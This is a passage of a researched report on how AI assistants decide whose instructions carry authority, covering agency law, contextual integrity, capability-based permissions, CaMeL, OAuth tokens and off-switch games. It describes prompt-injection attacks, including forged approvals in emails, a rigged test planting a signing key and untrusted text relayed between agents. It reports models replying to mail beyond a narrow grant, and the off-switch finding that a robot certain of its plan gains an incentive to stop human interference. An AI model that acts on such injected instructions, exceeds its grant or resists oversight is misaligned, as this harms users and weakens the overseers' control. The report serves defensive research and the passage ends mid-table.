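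A principal's conduct can include silence. In *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate*, a Texas appeals court quoted the Restatement's comment that silence may count as conduct when a reasonable person would have objected. If Dana has watched Sam give her assistant instructions in a group chat for months, her silence is some evidence that he may instruct it. But if she hasn't opened Lee's message, her silence isn't evidence that she approves of it.

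**Ratification** is approval after the fact. If the assistant buys Dana a non-refundable ticket without permission and she then says she is happy with it, she has ratified the purchase. According to The Business Professor's *Agent Authority to Contract for Business*, a principal can also ratify an act by accepting its benefits, as Dana might by taking the flight. The seller may be able to withdraw if it learns that the assistant lacked authority before she ratifies.

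An assistant can't rely on ratification when deciding whether to act, because Dana hasn't approved anything yet. It should also be careful about what it learns from her later approval. The Business Professor explains that implied ratification expands an agent's authority in future dealings. But Dana may have taken the flight only because the money was already spent, in which case she wouldn't want the assistant to do it again.

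### Where the legal analogy fails

Legally, an AI assistant isn't an agent. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, writes that a computer program cannot be one, even when it serves as an intermediary. A formal grant of authority may not change that. *Mandato* (2026), which describes digitally signed mandates for AI agents, acknowledges that legally interpreting these mandates as acts of delegation is "not settled doctrine".

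*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) argues that the problem is more basic than legal status. Agency law assumes that each relationship has one principal and one agent. But an AI assistant's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the product and the user, who usually can't see what the others have done. The law also assumes that agents can tell their principal from a third party, but an AI assistant has no reliable way to verify who is giving it an instruction.

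A human agent who betrays a principal may lose money, reputation or even freedom, and the law relies on this threat to encourage loyalty. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent has none of these to lose, so liability can't deter it.

The person instructing an AI agent may not be its principal. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of their paper, considers a traveller who tells Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The agent belongs to the airline, so the traveller is at best the third party, even though they may feel like the principal. The paper also notes that a major purpose of agency law is to protect third parties.

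This makes apparent authority a poor guide to what an assistant should do. A court uses it to decide whether Dana or the hotel should bear a loss that has already occurred, while an assistant needs to decide before anything happens. Actual authority fits better because it depends on what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. The requirement to trace authority to the principal's own conduct still makes sense too, since it doesn't depend on the assistant having money or a reputation.

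### Judging a request by its setting

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their account of delegation on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether passing on information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting as well as the information itself. A patient may tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor would normally violate those norms by telling the patient's employer.

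The theory describes a flow of information using five parameters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same parameters to an assistant's actions.

| Parameter | Question about the action | In Lee's message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | Lee, Dana or a thief |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | Whoever owns the new account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests does it affect? | Dana's company, Lee and possibly others |
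| Information type | What does the request involve? | A payment to new bank details |
| Transmission principle | What authorises it? | Dana's supposed approval, without Omar's |

"Sender" here means the source of the request, not the account that delivered it. The last row covers delegation. After filling in the table, the assistant must also judge whether the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user and is fair to other people.

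This explains why attacks that look different can have the same effect. A fake system message misleads the assistant about the sender, while a forged approval misleads it about the transmission principle. In both cases, the assistant's action would be appropriate if the false information were true.

To test the idea, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 act as an attacker, writing emails to an assistant running on the same model. The user had asked the assistant only to read mail, and the attacker tried to make it send some. The attacker could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Its most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user. If the assistant rejected a broad claim of consent, the attacker narrowed the claim until it covered only the action the attack required.

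The theory is useful for finding such weaknesses, but its five parameters don't determine which norms apply. Finance departments differ in who may approve what, so Dana's assistant would still need to learn that Omar approves new accounts.

### Do models respect the limits of a grant?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also ran three experiments on how well models respect the scope of a delegation. The first was the test with pairs of work emails, with and without a claim of authority. Under the narrow grant, the user asked only for a summary, but both models often replied to the emails anyway. The researchers also tried a broad grant, in which the user asked the assistant to review the mail and reply to confirm receipt. The table shows how often each model replied.

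| Model | Narrow grant, no claim | Narrow grant, claim | Broad grant, no claim | Broad grant, claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Both models followed the broad grant. Narrowing it cut LLaMA's reply rate by 44 to 48 percentage points, but SecAlign's by only 12 to 15. SecAlign's security training therefore seems to have made it less sensitive to what the user had allowed. The user's words rightly influenced both models more than the claims in the email did, but not enough.

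The second experiment used 300 scenarios about email, code, project management and finance to test whether a history of working together helps. In each one, the user let another person direct the assistant for a certain kind of work, without listing what this didn't cover. That person then asked for something outside the permission they had been given. Some requests were only slightly outside it, but 129 involved things like destroying data or impersonating someone.

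In one version, the person made the improper request immediately after the grant. In the other, they first made one, three, five or ten proper requests. The table shows how often models carried out the improper request.

| Model | Without a history | With a history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

With a history, the models still carried out 93% to 94% of proper requests, about the same as without one, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to act. Earlier requests apparently work as examples of what the user meant. This resembles actual authority, where an agent's reasonable belief can rest on everything the principal has said and done.

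But a history can also mislead an assistant. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who takes part early on could make improper requests seem normal later. And if the proper requests in the test resembled the earlier ones, the results don't show how an assistant would treat an unusual request that the grant covers. Dana might let Sam handle her travel, and after ten hotel bookings he might ask for a rental car. An assistant that relied too heavily on the earlier bookings would refuse him, even though the car is part of her travel.

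The third experiment used forwarded threads that mixed a permitted request with a forbidden one. The models wrote to outsiders far less often once the user had said that such messages needed approval. The contacts weren't labelled as inside or outside the organisation, so the models had to infer this from email addresses, which may explain some of the mistakes. But the sharp fall suggests that the models could usually identify outsiders when the instructions required it. Contextual integrity treats the two requests as separate flows that each need their own authority, even in the same thread.

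A sentence about what a grant doesn't cover therefore seems well worth writing. However, the researchers caution that too strict a boundary may block useful work, and users who delegate casually may not mention one at all.

### The case for strict separation

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for autonomous agents, because they encounter legitimate instructions everywhere. This criticism is more interesting because Abdelnabi also co-wrote the paper that introduced SEP. But the case for strict separation is stronger than these experiments suggest.

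Penman compares his mark to the NX ("no-execute") bit, which marks parts of a computer's memory as data that the processor must not run as code. The processor doesn't check whether the data looks trustworthy. A mark on text is appealing for a similar reason, because an attacker can always make the text more convincing but can't remove the mark.

In one test, the attacker was another model, GLM 5.2, which had information that the software marked the whole passage and tried 222 ways to get around the marking. All its direct claims of authority failed, including fake quotations from trusted sources and labels marking the attacker's own text as trusted. Contextual judgement did much worse against forged approvals in the test that produced the 96.7% result, although the two tests used different models and attackers.

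Separation can also leave a document's contents readable. With the mark in place, Qwen quoted all 500 test passages exactly. It could therefore read "Dana has approved this payment" and report it as a claim without treating it as an order. This partly answers the objection that separation makes an assistant ignore real approvals. The objection is stronger against systems such as CaMeL, which keep untrusted text away from the model that acts. According to figures Penman collected, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 86.6% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without CaMeL and 74.2% with it. Qwen completed 90.7% without Penman's mark and 89.7% with it.

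The mark can fail even when nobody delegates. An attacker with access to the model's weights got past it in 72% of cases, or 14% after further training. False claims are a more basic problem. An automated attacker got a hardened version to follow a planted instruction or premise on 31.4% of test items, and most of these attacks used false premises. A forged approval in Lee's message would be one such premise. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no policy can block every false claim it can't verify without also blocking some true ones.

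The choice should depend on the task. Strict separation suits tasks where the user's words determine what the assistant will do, such as summarising a report, translating a letter or finding the total on an invoice. The document only supplies material, so the user loses almost nothing if the assistant ignores every instruction in it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that separation is justified for simple uses like these.

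In other tasks, such as installing software from a README, following the expenses file or answering a quiz, the user has left some of the decisions to the document. For these tasks, the assistant needs the user to give the document limited authority, ideally by stating what it may and may not decide. If the document had no authority, the assistant couldn't do the task, but if it had all of the user's authority, anyone who can edit it could act as the user.

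Dana's mail falls somewhere in between. She wants the assistant to respond to requests from many people, but hasn't let those people decide how it spends money. It can answer a colleague who asks when she will be back, because that is part of the routine mail she told it to handle. When Lee writes that Dana approved the payment and asks for the money today, the assistant can treat the approval as a claim to check and the request as coming from someone she hasn't authorised to direct it.

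## What can credentials settle?

Before making a transfer, a bank asks for a credential, which is evidence of identity or permission that an impostor can't easily produce, such as a login or a digital signature. It doesn't rely on how much the request sounds like its customer. On one view, AI assistants should work the same way. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that developers should build limits on an agent's authority into the surrounding system instead of relying on how the model behaves. Ordinary software would then check whose request it is and what that person may do, so the model wouldn't have to guess.

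In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish authentication, which establishes who somebody is, from authorization, which determines whether they may have a particular thing done. Lee can prove that he is Lee and still have no right to direct Dana's assistant. The researchers want software to check authorization every time an agent uses a tool, because by then the action may be many steps removed from the user's request.

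This view is attractive because software that looks up a permission returns the same result however persuasive an email is. A model that rejects 99 forged approvals may still accept the hundredth.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the file for debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

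A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy's example is a compiler that "serves two masters". It was supposed to use Tymshare's authority to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority applied to each.

The obvious repairs didn't work. Tymshare couldn't block the compiler from writing to other directories, because customers had good reasons to ask for that. It couldn't block writes to the compiler's own directory either, since some people were entitled to put files there. Blocking writes to the billing file alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a command that let a program select which of two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

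Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a thing and also grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it. The compiler would hold a separate capability for the statistics file and use it only for statistics.

Dana's assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. Dana gave it permission to pay, and Lee supplies the account number. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a program acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. With capabilities, Lee would have to attach permission to the request, such as a token from the company's payment system that is good for one payment of one invoice to one account. The assistant could then pay without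 working out whether the quotation from Dana was real. A thief who had invented the approval would have no token to attach, and one who found a real token in Lee's mailbox could use it only to pay Lee.

### "Says" and "speaks for"

Tokens and logins are useful only if software can derive a decision from them. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) worked out a logic for this in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*. They use "principal" more broadly than this report usually does, for any source of a statement, including machines and network connections.

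The logic has two basic expressions. "A says s" means that the system may proceed as though A had made the statement s, even if A is absent and has never seen it. "A speaks for B" means that whatever A says, the system can take B to have said as well:

If A speaks for B, and A says s, then B says s.

Only a channel, such as a keyboard or an encrypted connection, can make a statement to a computer directly. Dana types, and a login session carries the words. The system therefore needs a reason to believe that the session speaks for her, and it gets one from the handoff rule:

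If A says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A.

The rule also applies when the statement comes from someone who already speaks for A. If Dana's company trusts its login service to speak for its employees, the service can establish that a particular session speaks for Dana.

Each protected action has an access list of the principals allowed to request it. The software grants a request if it can build a chain from the channel to a principal on the list, and otherwise refuses. An entry can name two people jointly, and then both must make the request.

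Suppose the list requires both Dana and Omar to request a payment to a new account. If each of them does so through their own session, the chain is complete.

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The login service says that session 41 speaks for Dana | The service's signature |
| 2 | Session 41 speaks for Dana | Handoff rule |
| 3 | Session 41 says "Pay Lee's invoice to the new account" | The request arrived on it |
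| 4 | Dana says "Pay Lee's invoice to the new account" | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Omar says the same | The same steps for his session |
| 6 | Dana and Omar jointly say it | Steps 4 and 5 |

Lee's message gives a shorter chain.

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lee's mail account speaks for Lee | The mail service's login |
| 2 | The account says that Dana says "Pay it to the new account" | The message |
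| 3 | Lee says that Dana says "Pay it to the new account" | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Dana says "Pay it to the new account" | None |

The logic has a separate symbol for quoting, and Lampson and colleagues point out that someone who quotes another person "could be mistaken or lying". To get from step 3 to step 4, the assistant would need a statement from Dana that Lee speaks for her when he quotes her.

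In this logic, an assistant with delegated authority makes a payment by telling the payment system, in effect, that Dana says to pay. The payment system accepts this because Dana has stated that the assistant may act for her by quoting her, and the assistant has accepted the job. The request then comes from "the assistant for Dana", which the access list can treat differently from Dana herself. The delegation typically expires after about 30 minutes unless she renews it. Lee's message has the same form as the assistant's request and lacks only the delegation, which, as in agency law, he can't create by asserting it.

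Dana could supply the missing link by letting Lee speak for her, but he could then approve his own invoices. It would be safer for her to sign the approval digitally with a secret key, so that anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. The signature would remain valid when forwarded, so the assistant could verify an approval that came through Lee without trusting him. The signed text would have to name the invoice and the account, because a genuine signature on "Yes, pay it to the new account" might have been meant for last month's invoice. Omar would have to sign too.

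This logic cannot represent the 75% chance that Dana approved. Lampson and colleagues want systems to be "fail-secure", which means that a fault in an untrusted part may cause the system to deny access it should have granted, but never to grant access it should have denied. An assistant that handled Dana's mail this way would wrongly refuse some requests in order to avoid wrongly acting on others.

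### Logins and tokens for agents

Many websites already use a standard called OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give one service access to their account on another without sharing a password. For example, a traveller can let an online calendar read their itinerary from an airline. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending this system to AI agents with three tokens:

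- a user token, which identifies the person;
- an agent token, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits;
- a delegation token, which the person signs and which refers to the other two, sets the scope of the delegation and says when it expires.

A hotel's website could use these credentials to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for Dana, and that she has allowed it to book rooms. South and colleagues would keep her card with the booking service instead of putting the number in the prompt and asking the model to stay within a budget. The service can enforce a spending limit even if somebody has misled the model.

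At present, agents often log in as the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that a service can tell them apart. A bank could then let Dana transfer more money than her assistant can.

The standards still have gaps. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that the user is present to consent and that a delegation goes only one step. A related standard, CIBA, solves the first problem by letting the user approve a request on another device, so Dana could approve a payment on her phone while her assistant runs elsewhere. The second problem is harder, because no widely deployed token carries a chain of delegations that others can verify. If a developer's coding agent passes a job to a ticketing agent, Ibrahim and Li explain, OAuth would need several nested tokens with fixed contents, but agents may come up with actions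 that nobody listed in advance. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that the newer protocols for linking agents to tools and to each other make systems easier to connect but don't establish trustworthy delegation.

### Fixing permissions before the agent reads anything

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies Hardy's idea to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, first gives a language model only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and asks which files and commands the job will need. Ordinary software turns the answer into a list of permissions and freezes it before any agent reads the files. When one agent hands part of the job to another, it can pass on only permissions from that list, and the software checks every action against the permissions of the agent that attempts it.

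In their example, a developer wants some failing tests fixed. One agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has rigged a test to output an official-looking note asking for a new signing key, which is actually the attacker's, to be put in a certain file. The agent that reads the note can't edit files, so the attack fails even if that agent treats the note as genuine.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small repair jobs, with an injected instruction in each of five places. Each arrangement had 75 runs.

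| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user can do | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| A standard list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| A list made for the job, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The standard list of forbidden actions was almost useless because the injected actions looked like normal work on the project. The shared list did better, but it had to allow edits so the bug could be fixed, and this let the agent reading the test output make edits too.

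CapScope didn't improve the model's judgment. The model still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the software blocked it in nearly all of those 34. The model often tried again after a refusal, which helps explain why the runs took more than twice as long. The test covered only one model and five small Python projects, so the exact rates may not carry over to other work, but the mechanism should.

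The same separation would work for Dana's inbox. One agent could read mail and draft replies but not make payments, while another could pay only registered suppliers at their registered accounts. Even if Lee's message convinced the first agent, no money would go to the new account.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also tracks where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

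1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted material, and writes a short program for the task.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material. It can't use tools and only returns values, such as a name or an address.
3. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels against security policies before each tool call.

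Suppose the user wants to send Bob a message, and Bob's address is somewhere in a group chat. An attacker who writes in the chat can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never sees the chat. But the attacker could still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address, which the policies are meant to catch.

One policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text. It would block the payment to Lee's new account, but it would also block payment of any emailed invoice, since the invoice supplies the amount. A finance department would need a more specific rule, perhaps one that allows account numbers only from its own supplier register.

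Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the program before it runs. If a policy requires approval before a certain step and the program doesn't include a request for approval, the checker returns the faulty sequence to the planning model for repair. In Dana's case, the repair would be to ask Omar before paying.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests have found larger drops in task completion, including the drop of about 12 points for Claude 4 Sonnet in the figures that Penman collected.

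In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents, using five models and no security policies. Giving each agent its own CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL could prevent few attacks on those two models in the attack test, because only 1.5% and 0% succeeded without it. But the attacks didn't adapt to the models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the 0% as general immunity.

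Security policies can reduce task completion much more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on halved CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own system, whose checks are always on, did about as well as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The loss therefore seems to depend heavily on how developers design the checks. Garby and colleagues also found flaws in CaMeL's tracking that could let a program leak a secret, and they used computer-checked proofs to rule out such leaks in their own design.

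The attacks that still worked on teams of CaMeL agents are especially relevant to reported instructions. In one demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. The database of applications contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent put the summary into a sentence addressed to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated everything in that sentence as its user's request, so it sent the summary to both Julie and the outsider.

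Every agent had followed the rules, and the messaging agent was right about who had sent the request. But "the coordinator says that the database says s" had become "the coordinator says s", which Lampson and colleagues' logic doesn't allow. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending untrusted values in a separate field that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. After this change, no attack in their test succeeded, but the completion rate fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

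### What a valid credential leaves open

A login shows which account made a request. If a colleague uses Dana's unlocked laptop, an assistant can reason validly from "session 41 speaks for Dana" and still wrongly conclude that the request is Dana's. Short sessions limit the damage but don't prevent this. Dana can also make a real request without a valid login, for example from a hotel computer.

A login also doesn't show what someone meant, as with Omar's ambiguous "Yes, go ahead" in the group chat. It doesn't show who wrote each part of a request either. CaMeL treats the user's whole prompt as trusted, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as a gap. If Dana pastes Lee's email into her request, the planning model treats his words as hers.

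Someone also has to write the permissions. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and accounts, from limits on tasks. Software can reliably enforce limits on resources, but people usually think in terms of tasks. They suggest that the user describe the limits in ordinary language, a model translate them into formal rules, and the user check the result. "Handle my travel" might become permission to spend up to $900 on flights through the company's booking site. That rule would stop the assistant from sending Dana's passport to a stranger, but it would allow a $400 flight with two nine-hour layovers and forbid a $950 replacement when the airline cancels the original.

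A model still has to guess what the user wants, as it does at the start of every CapScope run. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the model left out a permission that the job needed. Guessing at this stage is much safer, though, because the model hasn't yet read anything an attacker wrote, unless the attacker chose the file names. The model also guesses once, rather than again for every email, and the user can inspect that guess.

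The hardest remaining case is a genuine but unsigned approval. People approve things on the phone, in corridors and in emails that say "fine by me", and a system that accepts only signatures would reject all of these. How much a missing signature matters depends on how often Dana signs her approvals. If forgers can never sign and she signs 99% of her approvals, the lack of a signature lowers the probability that she approved Lee's payment from 75% to 3%. If she signs 5%, it falls only to 74%. Credentials can therefore make unsigned requests easy to judge, but only in organisations where nearly everyone uses them.

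### Sending the rest back to the user

Supporters of credentials can reasonably reply that the assistant should ask. In CapScope, when the software blocks something, the user can approve one extra permission, which the software records as a new grant. The model can't approve its own request. If Dana taps "approve" on her phone, the approval counts as hers, so the assistant has the statement that was missing from Lee's message and no longer needs to estimate whether he quoted her correctly. The software can also send the question to whoever is on the access list, which for a new bank account includes Omar.

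If the screen asking for approval shows the assistant's summary of Lee's email, Lee has helped to write the question, so the account number and the amount should come from the payment system. South and colleagues also warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who see too many requests approve them without reading.

Asking also takes time, and Dana may be on a plane while Lee waits for his money. A fixed rule can require confirmation for every payment to a new account, because software can recognise a new account, but software can't so easily recognise when Dana might not have meant what she seems to have said. South and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to determine which requests need explicit approval, and that mistakes lead either to needless questions or to serious actions that nobody checked. For requests that no fixed rule covers, the assistant still has to judge how likely it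 is to be wrong and how much a mistake would matter.

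## Should an assistant act, ask or refuse when it is unsure whose request it is?

Given the evidence in Lee's message, there is a 24.6% chance that Dana never approved the payment. Whether the assistant should take that risk depends on how much harm it would do by making an unapproved payment, compared with holding up an approved one.

Let q be the probability that a request is false, A the cost of a wrongful action and R the cost of a wrongful refusal. Acting is a mistake only if the request is false, so its expected cost (the average over many such cases) is qA. Refusing is a mistake only if the request is genuine, so its expected cost is (1 − q)R. Acting is better when

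qA < (1 − q)R

which rearranges to

q < R / (A + R)

Suppose paying a thief would cost $10,000 and wrongly refusing Lee would cost $100 in late fees and bad feeling. Suppose also, for these calculations, that Dana could approve the new account without Omar. The assistant should then pay only if the chance that the request is false is below 100 / 10,100, or about 0.99%.

Suppose Lee also asks the assistant to put a phone call in Dana's calendar, with the same 24.6% chance that she never agreed to it. A wrong entry would cause her $2 worth of trouble, and a missing one $10 worth.

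| Request | A | R | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $10,000 | $100 | 0.0099 | $2,462 | $75 |
| Calendar note | $2 | $10 | 0.83 | $0.49 | $7.54 |

The assistant should add the call but not make the payment, although it is equally unsure about both.

All these costs are invented, but the decision about the payment doesn't depend on their exact values. Acting is better than refusing only if A is less than R multiplied by the odds that the request is genuine, which are about 3 to 1. If R is $100, paying is better only if a wrongful payment costs less than about $306. Even if the base rate of false messages were 0.1% instead of 2%, the new account would raise the chance that this one was false to 1.6%. The expected cost of paying would then be about $158, compared with $98 for refusing.

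R should be above zero if refusing can do harm. Anthropic's constitution for Claude states that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'" and that failing to help usually has a downside. If R were zero, the threshold would also be zero, and the assistant would never act while it had any doubt.

### Asking as a third choice

Suppose asking Dana takes $5 worth of her attention, and she answers immediately and correctly. Asking then costs $5 whether or not the request is genuine. That is less than the expected cost of paying if q is above 0.05%, and less than the expected cost of refusing if q is below 95%. So the assistant should pay if it is almost certain that the request is genuine, refuse if it is almost certain that it is false, and ask otherwise.

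For the calendar note, a $5 question is never worthwhile, because a correct answer saves at most AR / (A + R), or $1.67, and only at the threshold. Anthropic's constitution also lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimal rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject an uncertain case instead of classifying it. In the loss-based version that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces to Chow, the system abstains when the expected loss from its best guess is higher than the loss from abstaining. Someone can then classify the rejected cases by hand, so Chow's "reject" is closer to asking Dana than to refusing Lee. The rule is optimal only if the system's probabilities are right, which is a demanding condition for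 an assistant that has to guess its base rate.

Horvitz applied similar reasoning to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

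Horvitz assigned a utility to each of four outcomes, according to whether the program acted and whether the user wanted it to. The program should act when the probability that the user wants help is above the point where acting and not acting have equal expected utility. That point is A / (A + R), the same threshold as before, expressed as the probability that a request is genuine. If the program can also ask, there are two thresholds instead of one.

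These thresholds change with the situation. Unwanted help is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program needs to be more certain before acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program can act on weaker evidence. A thief could exploit this by claiming to be in a hurry. If the assistant believed the claim in Lee's message that a delay would cost $1,000, the threshold for paying would rise from 1% to 9%. The assistant should therefore be as sceptical of claims about urgency as it is of the quotation from Dana.

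### Choosing a question with a language model

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model do this calculation in conversation. The value of a question is how much better the agent expects its final decision to be once it has the answer. The method works as follows:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It proposes several questions with a limited set of answers, and predicts how likely each answer is.
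3. It revises its probabilities for each imagined answer and calculates how good its best action would then be.
4. It asks the question with the largest expected gain after subtracting the cost of asking. If no question is worth its cost, it acts.

The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence reaches a fixed level, which developers have to tune for each task. Dong and colleagues compared the methods on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with diagnoses, worth 10, it scored 14.14 when the penalty for asking was low, while the best fixed confidence level scored 11.49. A fixed level does worse here because it requires the same certainty about an animal as about a disease.

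These tests involved uncertainty about what a user wanted, and no impostor was trying to influence the model's probabilities. The method would also need reliable probabilities to work for Dana. If the model put the chance of a false request at 0.01% when it was really 24.6%, it would not ask.

### Slow answers and wrong answers

Dana is travelling, so she may not answer immediately. Suppose each day of waiting costs $10 if her approval is genuine and nothing if it is false. If she takes two days to reply, the expected cost of asking rises from $5 to about $20. Asking is still much better than refusing, and it remains the cheaper choice unless she takes more than about nine days.

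A deadline makes delay more serious, because an answer tomorrow won't help if the payment is useless after tonight. The assistant will have bothered Dana with a question and still missed the deadline. But a question does so much less harm than a wrongful refusal that asking is worthwhile if there is at least a 7% chance that Dana will reply in time.

Wrong answers are a bigger problem. Suppose that when a request is false, Dana approves it by mistake with probability e, and when it is genuine, she rejects it by mistake with probability f. If the assistant follows her answer, the expected cost is

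C + qeA + (1 − q)fR

where C is the cost of asking. With e at 2% and f at 1%, this comes to about $55. Almost all of it is the risk of a mistaken "yes". If Dana wrongly approved 3% of false requests, asking her would cost about $80, which is worse than refusing without asking. People who receive too many requests for approval may well make mistakes at that rate, so the assistant should save its questions for the cases that matter.

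An assistant can sometimes find the answer without asking anyone. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) proposes that an agent ask the user when the goal is unclear, and check the outside world when the goal is clear but other facts are missing. Dana's approval doesn't fit clearly into either case, because it concerns what she wants but may also be recorded in her sent mail.

With the earlier figures for that search, checking the sent mail would lower the expected cost from $75 to about $40 if Dana couldn't be reached. If she could be reached at a cost of $5, though, the assistant should ask her even after finding a matching approval, because the remaining fraud risk of about 0.4% on $10,000 is an expected loss of about $41.

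### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used similar reasoning to study when a machine has an incentive to let a person switch it off. In their game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain whether its plan would help or harm them.

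If the person always allows good plans and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

where U is the value of the plan to the person, compared with doing nothing. The first term is what the robot would lose on average by giving up good plans, and the second is what it would lose by carrying out bad ones. If Lee's payment is worth $100 when genuine and −$10,000 when false, the terms are $75 and $2,462. The advantage of waiting is therefore $75, which is exactly what a free and correct answer from Dana would save.

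If the robot is certain that its plan is good, Δ is zero and it has no reason to wait. If it also thinks the person might make a mistake, it has a reason to prevent them from interfering. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version where the person first communicates a preference. It similarly concludes that, when people reason imperfectly, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

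Deferring isn't always right, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, they derive the advantage of waiting when people make mistakes:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. E[π′] measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the plan's true value. Waiting is therefore most useful when the robot is unsure and the person decides well, and least useful when the robot is nearly sure and the person decides almost at random, as the toddler would. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human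 error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful. The loss in usefulness is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether its code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

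| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
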